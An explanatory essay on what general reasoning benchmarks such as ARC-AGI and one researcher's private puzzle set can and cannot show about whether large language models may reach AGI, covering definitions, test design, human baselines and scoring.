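# Using general reasoning benchmarks to judge whether large language models can reach AGI, and their limits as evidence

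## The question and the argument from test scores

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence. The leading candidates today are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but researchers disagree about whether they can reach AGI. One popular way to investigate is to write reasoning problems, keep them out of the models' training data, and track how each new model scores on them. People take low or flat scores as a sign that the models lack something essential, and rising scores as a sign that they are acquiring it.

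That reading relies on several inferences to get from a handful of answers to a claim about a whole technology. Two people can accept the same score and still disagree about every inference drawn from it.

### Models and benchmarks

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, the first stage uses billions or trillions of examples. Because the training data is so large, it is hard to be sure that any given problem is new to the model.

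A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out long working before it answers. The same report gives a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model that did not write out working replied "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and answered correctly.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress because they are easy to rerun and the same for everyone. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so they treat a model that does well on mathematics problems as having mathematical reasoning.

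### Fluid intelligence, stored knowledge and general reasoning

Suppose a tester makes up this puzzle. K M P becomes P M K, T R T becomes R, and B D D F becomes F B. What does L S L G N become? The rule is to reverse the row and remove every letter that occurs more than once, so the answer is N G S.

Solving it takes a little knowledge (what a letter is, what reversing means), but it mostly requires finding a rule that nobody has stated. Psychologists call this ability fluid intelligence, which *AGC-Bench* (2026), a study of creativity in LLMs, describes as solving novel problems by induction and deduction. They call a person's stored knowledge, both facts and procedures, crystallized intelligence. Naming the capital of Mongolia takes stored knowledge and very little fluid intelligence.

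However, the letter puzzle could fall into either category, because what it tests depends on the solver's history as well as on the puzzle. Someone who had worked through a thousand puzzles about rows of letters might recognise this one as "reversal plus deletion" and solve it in seconds. An LLM's history is enormous and mostly out of view.

General reasoning here means the ability to solve problems unlike those one has practised, whatever their subject. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post by a writer known as eggsyntax, defines it similarly as thinking carefully and precisely, step by step, and being able to do so in novel situations. Eggsyntax points out that humans are not fully general reasoners either, at least without tools. For example, few people could play seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe in their heads. So the fair standard is the range of novelty that people can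 handle.

How much a small test can show also depends on what "general" means. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, distinguish generality as breadth of performance from intelligence as a hidden trait that produces the performance. They define breadth as a model's average success over the whole population of tasks that matter, and argue that evaluators need nothing more. If they are right, results on ten letter puzzles are weak evidence about the rest of a vast population of tasks. If a hidden trait exists, a few well-chosen puzzles might reveal it, much as a few symptoms can reveal a disease. Anyone who hopes to learn about AGI from a short list of puzzles is assuming that something like this trait exists.

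### Two definitions of AGI

Chollet, who was at Google when he wrote his paper, defines intelligence and not AGI as such. He thinks an absolute, universal AGI is an unsound goal, because any intelligence is general only over some range of tasks. What he proposes to measure is "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD_{T,C}}{\text{Priors}_{T} + \text{Exp}_{T,C}}\right]$$

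Here $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ the level of skill required at it, and $\omega_T$ the value one places on that skill. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system up to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. The fraction carries the idea, and Chollet defines its terms by the lengths of computer programs:

- $\text{Priors}$ is the share of the task's shortest solution that the system contained before training began.
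- $\text{Exp}$, for experience, is the relevant and new information that training supplied.
- $GD$, generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution still to be written by someone who already has the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training material.

A system therefore rates highly if it reaches a given skill with little built-in knowledge and little practice, on tasks where the test differs a lot from the training. If the best solution to the training material also solves the test, $GD$ is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's rating, however well the system performs.

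Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that stores situations with good responses to them. In a new situation, it returns the response to the nearest stored one. With unlimited training data, it could master any video game while remaining a lookup table. On this view, a human-level AGI would be a system that can learn what people can learn, from about as little practice and prior knowledge as people need.

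Nobody can apply the formula directly to an LLM, because only the relevant part of its training text counts as experience and there is no ready way to measure that part. Chollet calls a full accounting of prior knowledge impractical. A tester has to approximate by using tasks that neither the model nor its developers have seen, allowing little practice, and listing the knowledge the tasks assume. Chollet's own attempt became ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle and game benchmarks. Some readers doubt the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole notion reduces to it.

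Other researchers start from the range of human abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a system whose abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists based on a century of test results. A system needs 100 points to count as AGI, ten in each of ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

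By this count, GPT-4 (2023) had 27 points and GPT-5 (2025) had 57. Much stronger models have appeared since, but GPT-5's profile still shows how the definition works. It earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, seven points out of ten in on-the-spot reasoning, and none for storing long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that the psychological theory has an independent origin, but whoever builds the AI version decides how to adapt the theory's tests to machines, how to weight them (equally, in this case) and where to set the pass mark.

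The two definitions call for different tests, and the same machine could do well under one and badly under the other. A system that knew every subject but needed vast amounts of practice to learn anything new would earn many of Hendrycks and colleagues' points but do badly by Chollet's formula. Chollet wants stored knowledge kept out of the test as far as possible, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it a domain of its own. The letter puzzle also matters much more under Chollet's definition, where success on many unfamiliar puzzles of that sort is close to what matters most. Hendrycks and colleagues treat finding unstated rules as one of five abilities within on-the-spot reasoning, which is a tenth of the total, and a perfect puzzle solver with no lasting memory would still fall short of their definition of AGI.

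### Is it AGI, can it become AGI, and when?

People who argue about test scores often conflate three questions: whether today's models are AGI, whether models of this kind can become AGI, and when AGI will arrive. If today's models are AGI, the other two questions are settled. If they are not, their successors might still be. Even if LLMs can never become AGI, another kind of system might reach it soon.

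Whether today's models count as AGI depends heavily on how AGI is defined. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, used the line "Welcome to the AGI era". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) took this as a claim about history, because Brockman did not say that Astra had passed a test for AGI. Bauschard's own verdict was "proto-AGI".

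People usually treat benchmark results as evidence about what LLMs can become. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Chollet said that the best models scored below 1% and that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the benchmark's standard test set-up (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A rise of that size can support the claim that LLMs are progressing towards AGI without establishing that they have reached it.

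A post by eggsyntax discusses why the potential of LLMs matters so much to "timelines", the AI safety community's word for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. It is a "crux", meaning a point on which a disagreement depends. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the trend in model scale and found it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Chollet held that LLMs only appear to reason, because they have seen enough problems to match new ones to old patterns, and that no amount of scaling would change this. If Chollet was right, eggsyntax argued, dangerous AGI would require at least one major breakthrough beyond LLMs, and extending the trend was a poor way to predict the date. If nothing fundamental prevented LLMs from reasoning generally, Aschenbrenner's forecast became much more plausible.

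The post also distinguished what an LLM can do alone from what it can do with other software. Its author gave a 65% chance, with high uncertainty, that LLMs with such tools would progress to original AI research, and within months became more confident in LLMs' prospects. "Can LLMs become AGI?" is therefore several questions, depending on how much one may add to an LLM before it stops counting as one.

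Commenters on the post questioned how much the date of AGI depends on this question. One replied that doubt about LLMs mostly widens the range of possible dates, because if LLMs lack some key ingredient, a smaller system that has it might become powerful sooner than expected from the trend lines. Another expected LLMs to automate the search for better designs, and AGI to come from the designs they found. These are good objections. The potential of LLMs still matters to forecasts, but it doesn't follow that AGI is far off if LLMs cannot reason generally.

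Predicting AGI dates directly from benchmark curves is even riskier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, when human experts scored around 90%. Leading models later passed 90%. A forecaster who had used the experts' score as the threshold for AGI would have declared AGI before GPT-5 came out, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only 57 points out of 100.

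### Four steps from a score to a forecast

Suppose the tester writes ten puzzles about rows of letters, and a new model solves nine where its predecessor solved two. The argument from this result to a conclusion about the future of LLMs has four steps, and each can fail for a different reason.

1. *A score on these tasks.* The model got nine out of ten; this breaks if a puzzle is defective or the marking is wrong.
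2. *An ability at tasks of this kind.* The model can solve puzzles about rows of letters in general; this breaks if it had seen these ten before, or if ten are too few to rule out luck.
3. *General reasoning.* The model can find unstated rules in unfamiliar material of any sort; this breaks if its success comes from practice on similar puzzles, or from a trick that works only on them.
4. *The prospects of LLMs.* Models of this kind can become AGI; this breaks if AGI needs something that better reasoning does not bring, such as lasting memory.

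Defective tasks are a hazard. One benchmark that eggsyntax cited against LLMs involved planning meetings around a city, and a commenter found that the official solution to one of its tasks relied on a travel time the problem didn't give.

The step from solving puzzles to general reasoning has the longest record of failure. In the 1970s many researchers thought that playing chess well required the full range of rational thought. The psychologist and AI pioneer Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the abilities involved. Humans do use these abilities to play chess, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by other means. Chollet judges that neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it carried over to anything except similar board games. The inference is sound for a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and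 a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it, but a machine may have acquired the same skill in another way. Chollet applied the warning to his own puzzle, calling his hopes for what a solution would imply "highly speculative". The general issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds a difficulty that remains even when every step has good evidence behind it:

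$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Having good evidence for each of two inferences doesn't guarantee good evidence for making them in sequence. One study might show that scores on ten letter puzzles predict success on a thousand more. Another might show that AI systems which reason well through week-long projects go on to produce original research. Even if both were correct, they wouldn't show that puzzle scores predict original research, because "reasoning" means solving short written puzzles in the first study and working through long projects in the second. That conclusion would also require evidence that the first kind of reasoning predicts the second.

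More puzzles of the same kind do not supply that link. Nine correct answers, or a thousand more, fit the hypothesis that the model reasons generally and the hypothesis that it is good at short, self-contained letter puzzles equally well. Reynolds argues of AGI tests in general that telling such hypotheses apart requires changing the conditions that might account for the success. Here, the tester could hide the same rule in a set of invoices or let it emerge only after an hour of trial and error. Such evidence can accumulate, and Reynolds allows that a chain of links may reach a long way, but only as far as the links have been tested.

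The argument also runs in reverse, and for several years people mainly used it that way: the model fails the puzzles, so it cannot do tasks of this kind, so it lacks general reasoning, so LLMs will not become AGI. Prior exposure to the puzzles cannot explain a failure, but the model may have failed because the instructions were confusing or it had too little room for working. The last step also becomes much harder to justify, because it infers from one model's failure that no later LLM will ever succeed. Even while making the case for doubt, eggsyntax noted that critics had often said LLMs would never manage some task, only for the next version to manage it.

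## How one person builds a private set of reasoning problems

Anybody with access to a chatbot can write a set like the ten letter puzzles and try it on each new model. In about 2022, Rafael Harth, an independent researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong, wrote ten problems to measure progress towards AGI. Harth kept them private and decided to "freak out" if LLMs ever solved them. Harth's remarks on the scores, in *All of Rafael Harth's Comments + Replies*, openly describe how each result changed Harth's mind and show what happens when a tester skips a step.

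### Deciding which ability is in doubt

The first step is to name something that LLMs may be unable to do. Testers who skip this step tend to collect questions that seem hard to people, many of which are easy for a system trained on an enormous amount of text. In *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault give the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which scored 136 on an online IQ test from Mensa Norway. They consider the result absurd and blame the weight that IQ tests give to knowledge and speed.

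Harth doubted that LLMs could do sequential reasoning, in which each step depends on the ones before. A February 2025 post, *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, set out the theory behind this doubt. The theory is that the human brain has two separate components for intellectual work. A thought generator unconsciously produces the ideas that pop into one's head. A thought assessor works consciously, as when someone turns an idea over and gradually realises that it is worse than it seemed. According to the theory, LLMs have a generator but no specialised assessor, so they resemble a clever, well-read person who says the first thing that comes to mind.

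If that is right, most intelligence tests are shallower than they look. Harth recalled an IQ test on which the answer to most problems came either immediately or never, so there was nothing to assess. Harth argued that most benchmarks likewise mainly measure thought generation, at which LLMs went from subhuman to superhuman within a few years. A chain of dependent steps tests assessment better, because hardly anyone can guess its final answer.

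Harth admitted that the theory had a shaky foundation and said that a proper defence would take more than 20,000 words. Some commenters doubted that the brain has much special machinery for assessing thoughts. One pointed out that the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, already handles language, vision and games, and saw no reason why it couldn't also handle assessment.

The theory also predicts less than it first appears to. Harth accepted that a generator can, in principle, do any sequential reasoning by writing down one step, reading it back and writing the next. But one bad step ruins the chain unless the model detects it. Harth's problems therefore tested whether a model can detect its own mistakes well enough to finish a chain, which is useful to know whether or not the brain has two modules.

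### Writing problems that need the ability

The problems should require the ability in doubt and as little else as possible. In the post's example, seven cards lie in a circle, each with a number on it. Four of them, all adjacent, have two neighbours with the same number. The other three have neighbours with different numbers. The task is to work out what the seven numbers could be.

One might start by putting 0 on every card, but then all seven cards have matching neighbours. Changing one card to a 1 leaves five, because the changed card still sits between two 0s. A card's neighbours are two places apart, so the next idea is to alternate 0s and 1s. This works if the last card has a third number. In 0-1-0-1-0-1-2, the second to fifth cards have matching neighbours and the others do not.

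The puzzle requires almost no knowledge, and Harth thought it unlikely to resemble a known problem. It can also be solved mechanically, by starting with A-B-C-D-E-F-G, taking the four matching conditions one at a time, and changing a letter to make each one true. The result is A-B-A-B-A-F-B. Such a routine would be a defect in a test of inventiveness, but not in a test of whether a model can carry out several steps correctly.

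If a tester skips this step, the model may be able to answer from memory instead of reasoning. Harth rejected a question that another user had proposed as a test of reasoning because its answer was "definitely" in the training data.

The problems also need a range of difficulty. In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* that earlier systems already performed at about that level. The gold-medal systems failed the one "brutal" problem, but this ruled out only extremely rapid progress. If most problems in a set are either easy for current systems or far beyond them, ordinary improvement will barely change the score.

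### Trying the problems on people

Harth believed that most smart LessWrong users would solve all ten problems given enough time, but never tested this. Without testing the problems on people, it is hard to tell whether a model failed because it reasoned badly or because the problem was badly written. In the card puzzle, for example, "two neighbors with the same number" could mean that the neighbours match each other or that they match the card between them. Trying the puzzle on a few volunteers would quickly show whether this wording confuses people.

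Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault want testers to develop their tests on people before trying them on any model, since we have better intuitions about how intelligent people are than about how intelligent models are. They also want testers to publish the full distribution of human scores and explain how they recruited participants. A single figure for "human performance" isn't enough, because a model that scores 20% better than the average person might be at the 60th percentile or ahead of geniuses. Where a full distribution is impractical, they ask testers to report scores from at least two people or groups of different ability, with an honest estimate of where each falls in the population, and to test them under conditions as close as possible to the model's.

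Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault's own test shows how long it can take to collect human results. In their game, Starburst, players work out the physical laws of a fictional universe from observations of its sky. It takes people roughly 5 to 50 hours, and the two admit that they have very little human data. By contrast, half a dozen volunteers could have tried Harth's ten logic puzzles in an afternoon and told Harth whether any were broken and roughly how hard each one was.

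### Fixing the marking rule and repeating the runs

A tester should decide what counts as a correct answer before seeing any responses. The card puzzle has many solutions, so accepting only 0-1-0-1-0-1-2 would mean rejecting some correct answers. The tester has to accept any sequence that meets the puzzle's conditions.

Near misses are harder to score. When Harth gave the puzzle to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model found the key idea several times but submitted a wrong sequence. (DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, solved it.) A marker who has not decided how to score near misses can count such an answer as a success or a failure, depending on the result they hope for. The choice can also change a ranking. On Harth's private set, DeepSeek solved two problems and came very close on two more. Half marks for near misses would have given it three points, as many as the next model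 earned by solving three problems outright.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one attempt per problem is not enough. GPT-4 guessed at the card puzzle in April 2023 and was wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out its reasoning, but its first answer was still wrong. Harth reports that the updated version occasionally succeeded over repeated runs, which the old one never did. Scoring only the first answers would have given both versions zero and hidden the improvement. Harth did not report how many attempts each model had at the ten private problems, and with so few problems the margin of error is wide regardless.

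The tester should also record the exact model and settings. Harth tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, through a $20-a-month subscription that did not include the stronger o1-pro, so the low score was evidence about o1 rather than o1-pro.

When a model acts over many turns, the software around it matters too. In April 2026 the blogger Derek James built a text adventure with ten rooms and three hidden keys. Its hardest puzzle has a crank that rotates a room elsewhere in the dungeon, so the player has to turn the crank, walk away and find out what has changed. James also wrote a harness, the software that presents the game to a model, stores its notes and carries out its moves. Over four months he added a map, a list of hypotheses to revise after each move, and a diagram of causes and effects.

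Anthropic's Fable 5 worked out the rotating room in two of three trials but never escaped. In August, Claude Opus 5 completed the game in 76 moves, where perfect play takes 48, as James reports in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*. The model formed wrong hypotheses, tested them and dropped them, which James found convincingly human. But James had adjusted the harness the night before, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model. Running Fable 5 again in the new harness would have helped to show how much came from the harness change.

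### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

The last step is to write down, before testing, which score would change one's view and by how much. Harth did some of this. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and Stein-Perlman's LessWrong post *o3* (2024) reported that the model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Harth commented that progress on mathematics benchmarks was only slightly worrying, because the score on the private set was one out of ten, nothing had changed in the past year, and o3 would probably do no better. Another commenter expected o3 to solve two or three.

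DeepSeek then solved two. Harth was "pretty shocked", less by the number than by which problem it had solved. Harth "significantly" raised the probability that LLMs can scale to AGI, though not to 50%. Soon after, o3-mini-high, a smaller version of o3 run at its high-effort setting, solved three. Harth called this essentially the same result and remained slightly more impressed with DeepSeek.

One extra problem had changed Harth's mind and the next had hardly mattered. To explain this, Harth divided sequential reasoning into types:

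- **Type A** is sequential reasoning of any kind, including the card puzzle.
- **Type B** is the part of A in which the steps are hard to verify, such as judging a quiet chess move without a computer's help.
- **Type C**, probably a part of B, is inventing a concept that makes a problem easier to think about. Harth's example is "dietary fiber", a single term for many different molecules that makes nutrition easier to discuss.

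Harth thought AGI would need all three, though C might not be strictly necessary. The ten problems tested only type A, which Harth hypothesized LLMs would be bad at indefinitely. OpenAI's o1 had shown almost no improvement over GPT-4, which Harth had found reassuring. DeepSeek's answers and its arguments for them mostly refuted the hypothesis. Harth now expected LLMs to solve most of the remaining problems, so a score of five or eight would not change Harth's view as much. If LLMs solved all ten within a year, the probability would "definitely" pass 50%, and if they took three years, it probably would.

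These thresholds are more specific than most commentary on AI, but Harth named them only after the first surprise, when another user asked. They also don't fit the theory well. If types B and C are the remaining obstacles, solving more type A puzzles matters only if progress on A carries over to B and C, and Harth was unsure whether it does. Harth reported no newer score in comments up to spring 2025, and the one-year deadline passed in early 2026.

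The February 2025 post has the same weakness on a larger scale. In it, Harth estimated that AGI was more than ten years away, perhaps fifteen, because DeepSeek and o3 could manage about four consecutive steps, a number Harth admitted making up, whereas AGI would have to outdo what a smart person can work out in ten years. One commenter objected that the post never specified which tasks AI would remain bad at, and asked for examples or predictions about a particular benchmark. The commenter also noted that AI was already not much worse than the best 8th-graders at competition mathematics with numerical answers.

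Harth conceded that concrete examples would improve the post and argued that such comparisons involve only short stretches of human work. Harth thought the scale that matters runs from what a smart person can do in five minutes to what they can do in an hour, a day and so on, and knew of no benchmark that measured it. Harth considered mathematics problems, like "essentially all benchmarks", to be of the easiest type.

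The commenter then proposed measuring AI by the length of task, in human working time, that it succeeds at 50% of the time. Going from 30 minutes to 64 hours takes seven doublings, or three and a half years at six months per doubling. Harth did not expect steady doubling and thought models might instead gain one more reliable step every so many months.

The objection was a good one, because if every existing benchmark belongs to the easy type, no benchmark result can count against the forecast. The forecast's specific predictions have held up poorly. By August 2026, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra had solved ten mathematical problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. That is far more than four steps, and far more than slow, step-by-step growth would have produced in eighteen months. It is less clear what the proofs imply about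 types B and C, because Harth never named a task that would settle the question.

OpenAI's announcement also shows why a tester should settle on the problems before testing. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Ten proofs from ten attempts would suggest a much more reliable system than ten from five hundred. Harth's readers at least know that every score is out of the same ten problems.

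### What secrecy costs

Testers usually keep problems private so that later models cannot train on them. Harth gave no reason for withholding the ten problems, but did explain staying quiet about the theory earlier. Harth thought few people were focusing on sequential reasoning, and that drawing attention to the weakness would be risky until AI companies were clearly working on it anyway.

Because the problems are secret, nobody else can check the work. Outsiders cannot tell whether the problems require sequential reasoning, whether Harth's solutions and marking are correct, or whether people can solve them. DeepSeek's success on one problem moved Harth most, but readers know only that it was some kind of logic puzzle. Another user asked to see the three problems that models had solved. Publishing those would have let readers judge what the models had achieved, while the seven unsolved problems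 could have stayed private.

Outside checks matter more when the same person writes the problems, marks the answers and interprets the score. Harth admitted to wanting LLMs to be less important than they are, and to worrying "a lot" about being biased by this. The scores of two and three out of ten went against that wish, which is a reason to trust them. An independent marker would have been more valuable for the year when the score stayed at one, because that result matched the wish.

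A tester can make results from a private set easier to check without publishing any of the problems. The tester can make public the marking rule, the number of attempts, the model settings and the human scores. A trusted colleague can solve the problems and mark the answers independently. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of problems, so that anyone who later sees the file can confirm that it hasn't changed. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault say that nobody should take a benchmark seriously if its creators knowingly fail to report adequate human data. This is harsh on hobbyists, but they can report human data and still keep the problems secret.

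James published descriptions of the puzzles, their solutions and the model's mistakes, so readers can judge whether the crank puzzle requires exploration and causal reasoning. However, later models may train on these descriptions. After the success, James ran a contamination audit to check that hints had not leaked between parts of the system, but such an audit cannot show whether a model's training data included James's earlier posts about the game.

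### Whether new small sets are still worth building

Harth's ten problems are text-only, easy to grade, and solvable by expert humans within several hours. Epoch AI declares this combination obsolete in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). If someone wrote ten new logic puzzles today, a leading model would probably solve nearly all of them at the first attempt. Epoch AI advises dropping at least one of the three features, and each choice has a different drawback for a person working alone.

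Adding pictures takes the least work. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked at which step each part first appears. Top models scored around 40%, while informal trials suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour. Epoch AI thinks one person can still make an interesting benchmark of this sort in a week. But a model may fail because it misperceives a part, so a low score is weaker evidence about reasoning than a low score on a text puzzle.

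Longer tasks test reasoning harder, though James's dungeon lasted only four months. They also make human trials expensive, as Starburst shows, so Epoch AI's advice conflicts with the demand for full human data.

When a task is hard to grade, the score depends more on the marker's judgement, which is a serious problem when nobody else can see the answers. Epoch AI suggests using judges from existing institutions, as when official IMO judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. A private tester would have to find such judges and show them the problems.

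The remaining option is to set problems that no human has solved. Epoch AI has collected open mathematical problems for which a computer program can check a proposed solution. A tester cannot confirm beforehand that people can solve them, and finding suitable ones takes expertise. But there is no known solution to leak, so the tester can publish both the problems and the checking program.

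## How ARC-AGI is built, scored and run

ARC-AGI is similar to Harth's exercise but has paid staff, hundreds of human testers and published rules, whereas Harth worked alone with ten problems and no human trials. Chollet released the first version in 2019 alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence*. In April 2024 he and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds new versions, tests companies' models on them and holds an annual competition. Its donors include AI companies, but under its testing policy donors get no special access to unpublished tasks and no say in when results come out. Three outside academics review the methods, though not each result.

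ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) consist of puzzles on coloured grids, while ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small video games that come without instructions. ARC-AGI-3 scores are much harder to interpret than scores on the grid puzzles, partly because of how the foundation counts success and partly because of the software that connects a model to the games.

### Grid puzzles

A grid task shows a few solved examples, each with an input grid and an output grid, and then a new input. The solver must work out the rule and produce the missing output. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours.

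Here is a simple task of this type, with three examples on black grids of five rows and five columns:

- The first input has one blue cell, in the second row. In the output, the whole second row is blue.
- The second input has one red cell, in the fourth column. In the output, the whole fourth column is red.
- The third input has a blue cell in the top row and a red cell in the third column. In the output, the top row is blue and the third column is red, including the cell where they cross.

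The test input has blue cells in the first and fifth rows and a red cell in the second column. What is the output?

The first example could fit several rules, such as any coloured cell spreading along its row or the second row always turning blue. The second example rules out both, because red spreads down a column and the second row stays mostly black. So the colour decides the direction, and the third example shows that red covers blue where they cross. In the answer, the first and fifth rows are blue, except that the second column is red from top to bottom. No example had two blue cells, so the solver has to assume that each one spreads independently.

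A person sees each grid as coloured squares, while a model receives it as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour. The model must return the whole output grid in the same form, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

This format follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Three examples give very little practice, and every task has a different rule, so remembering the answer to one task doesn't help with the next. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but requires more steps. An ARC-AGI-2 version of the task above might have a small key in one corner showing which colour spreads in which direction, and the key might change from grid to grid. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

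### The knowledge that the tasks assume

Since nobody can list everything an LLM knows, the task designers restrict what a task requires. They allow only "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for the basic understanding of the world that people have from early childhood. In ARC-AGI-3 this covers four things:

- objects hold together, persist and can collide or hide one another;
- shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides, and connections;
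- things fall, bounce and keep moving;
- some things act on purpose.

The games' designers also ban numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Each game's name is a four-character code, because a descriptive title might reveal what to do.

The restriction is meant to make the test fair to both people and machines. If a task depended on chemistry, a low score might only mean that the solver had never studied chemistry. But the restriction only limits the knowledge a solver needs, so a model that has read about thousands of video games can still use that knowledge, which may help or mislead it.

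### Games with no instructions

Unlike the grid puzzles, which give the solver all the evidence at the start, ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to find it. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", so the player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. A player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though some games offer only a few of these options. Nothing happens between moves, so thinking slowly does not use up actions.

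The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes one game, cd82, which has a container of paint and a small picture in the top left corner. One key rotates the container and another pours the paint. To reproduce the picture, the player has to line up the container before pouring. Nobody tells the player that the picture is a target, so even a player who has worked out both keys still has to guess the goal and see how rotating the container affects the result.

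Each public game has six to ten levels. The first is a tutorial that a player can sometimes pass by luck, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The foundation set up its own game studio to make the games.

In one check, software played each game at random for up to a million actions to test whether levels could be won by luck. It was not supposed to win any level after the tutorial. The studio also aimed for levels that random play would win less than once in 10,000 tries. Random play wins the first level of a game called ls20 once in 355 tries, which the studio accepted because that level was a tutorial.

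The designers also checked for repetition by asking whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably shared too much, and a player who had learned one would have a head start on the other. This test applies Chollet's idea of measuring knowledge by program length.

### Which tasks are public

The foundation divides its tasks by who can see them. Anyone can download the public tasks. The foundation sends the semi-private ones to AI companies' models through the companies' online services, under agreements that the companies will not keep the data. Only a few trusted partners have the fully private tasks, and scores on those decide the annual competition.

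According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks and a larger public collection. This collection includes 400 training tasks from the first version, which teach the format and the core knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The public games are only a demonstration, and the designers deliberately left out many of the mechanics used in the private games.

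The foundation excludes public-game scores from its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves that people had made, without any understanding of the games.

The foundation has given conflicting answers on whether the public games are easier than the semi-private ones, which matters because companies often report scores on the public games. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calls the public games materially easier, for both people and AI. In its current testing policy, the foundation says that they are harder and that semi-private scores should be higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the foundation's original set-up, which fits the *ARC-AGI-3* report better. In either case, scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

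### Trying the tasks on people

Human testing became much more thorough with each version. For ARC-AGI-1, two people tried the private tasks, and *ARC Prize 2025* gives their scores as 97% and 98%. These scores show that the tasks are solvable, but two people are too few to estimate how well people in general would do.

More than 400 people attempted ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and the foundation kept only those that at least two people had solved. It therefore describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, which is easy to misread as a typical human score. According to a LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an average of nine or ten people attempted each semi-private task and about 4.8 solved it, which puts the average person's score at 53% or lower.

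For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation ran sessions three times a week at a testing centre in San Francisco. The *ARC-AGI-3* report records 486 participants from the general public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A session lasted 90 minutes and covered about nine games. Participants could try each game once. They were prompted to stop after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

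The single attempt matters because the test is meant to measure how people learn a new game. The foundation collected plenty of data from people playing online during a preview in 2025, but it could not use this as a standard because some players might have practised anonymously before logging in, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*.

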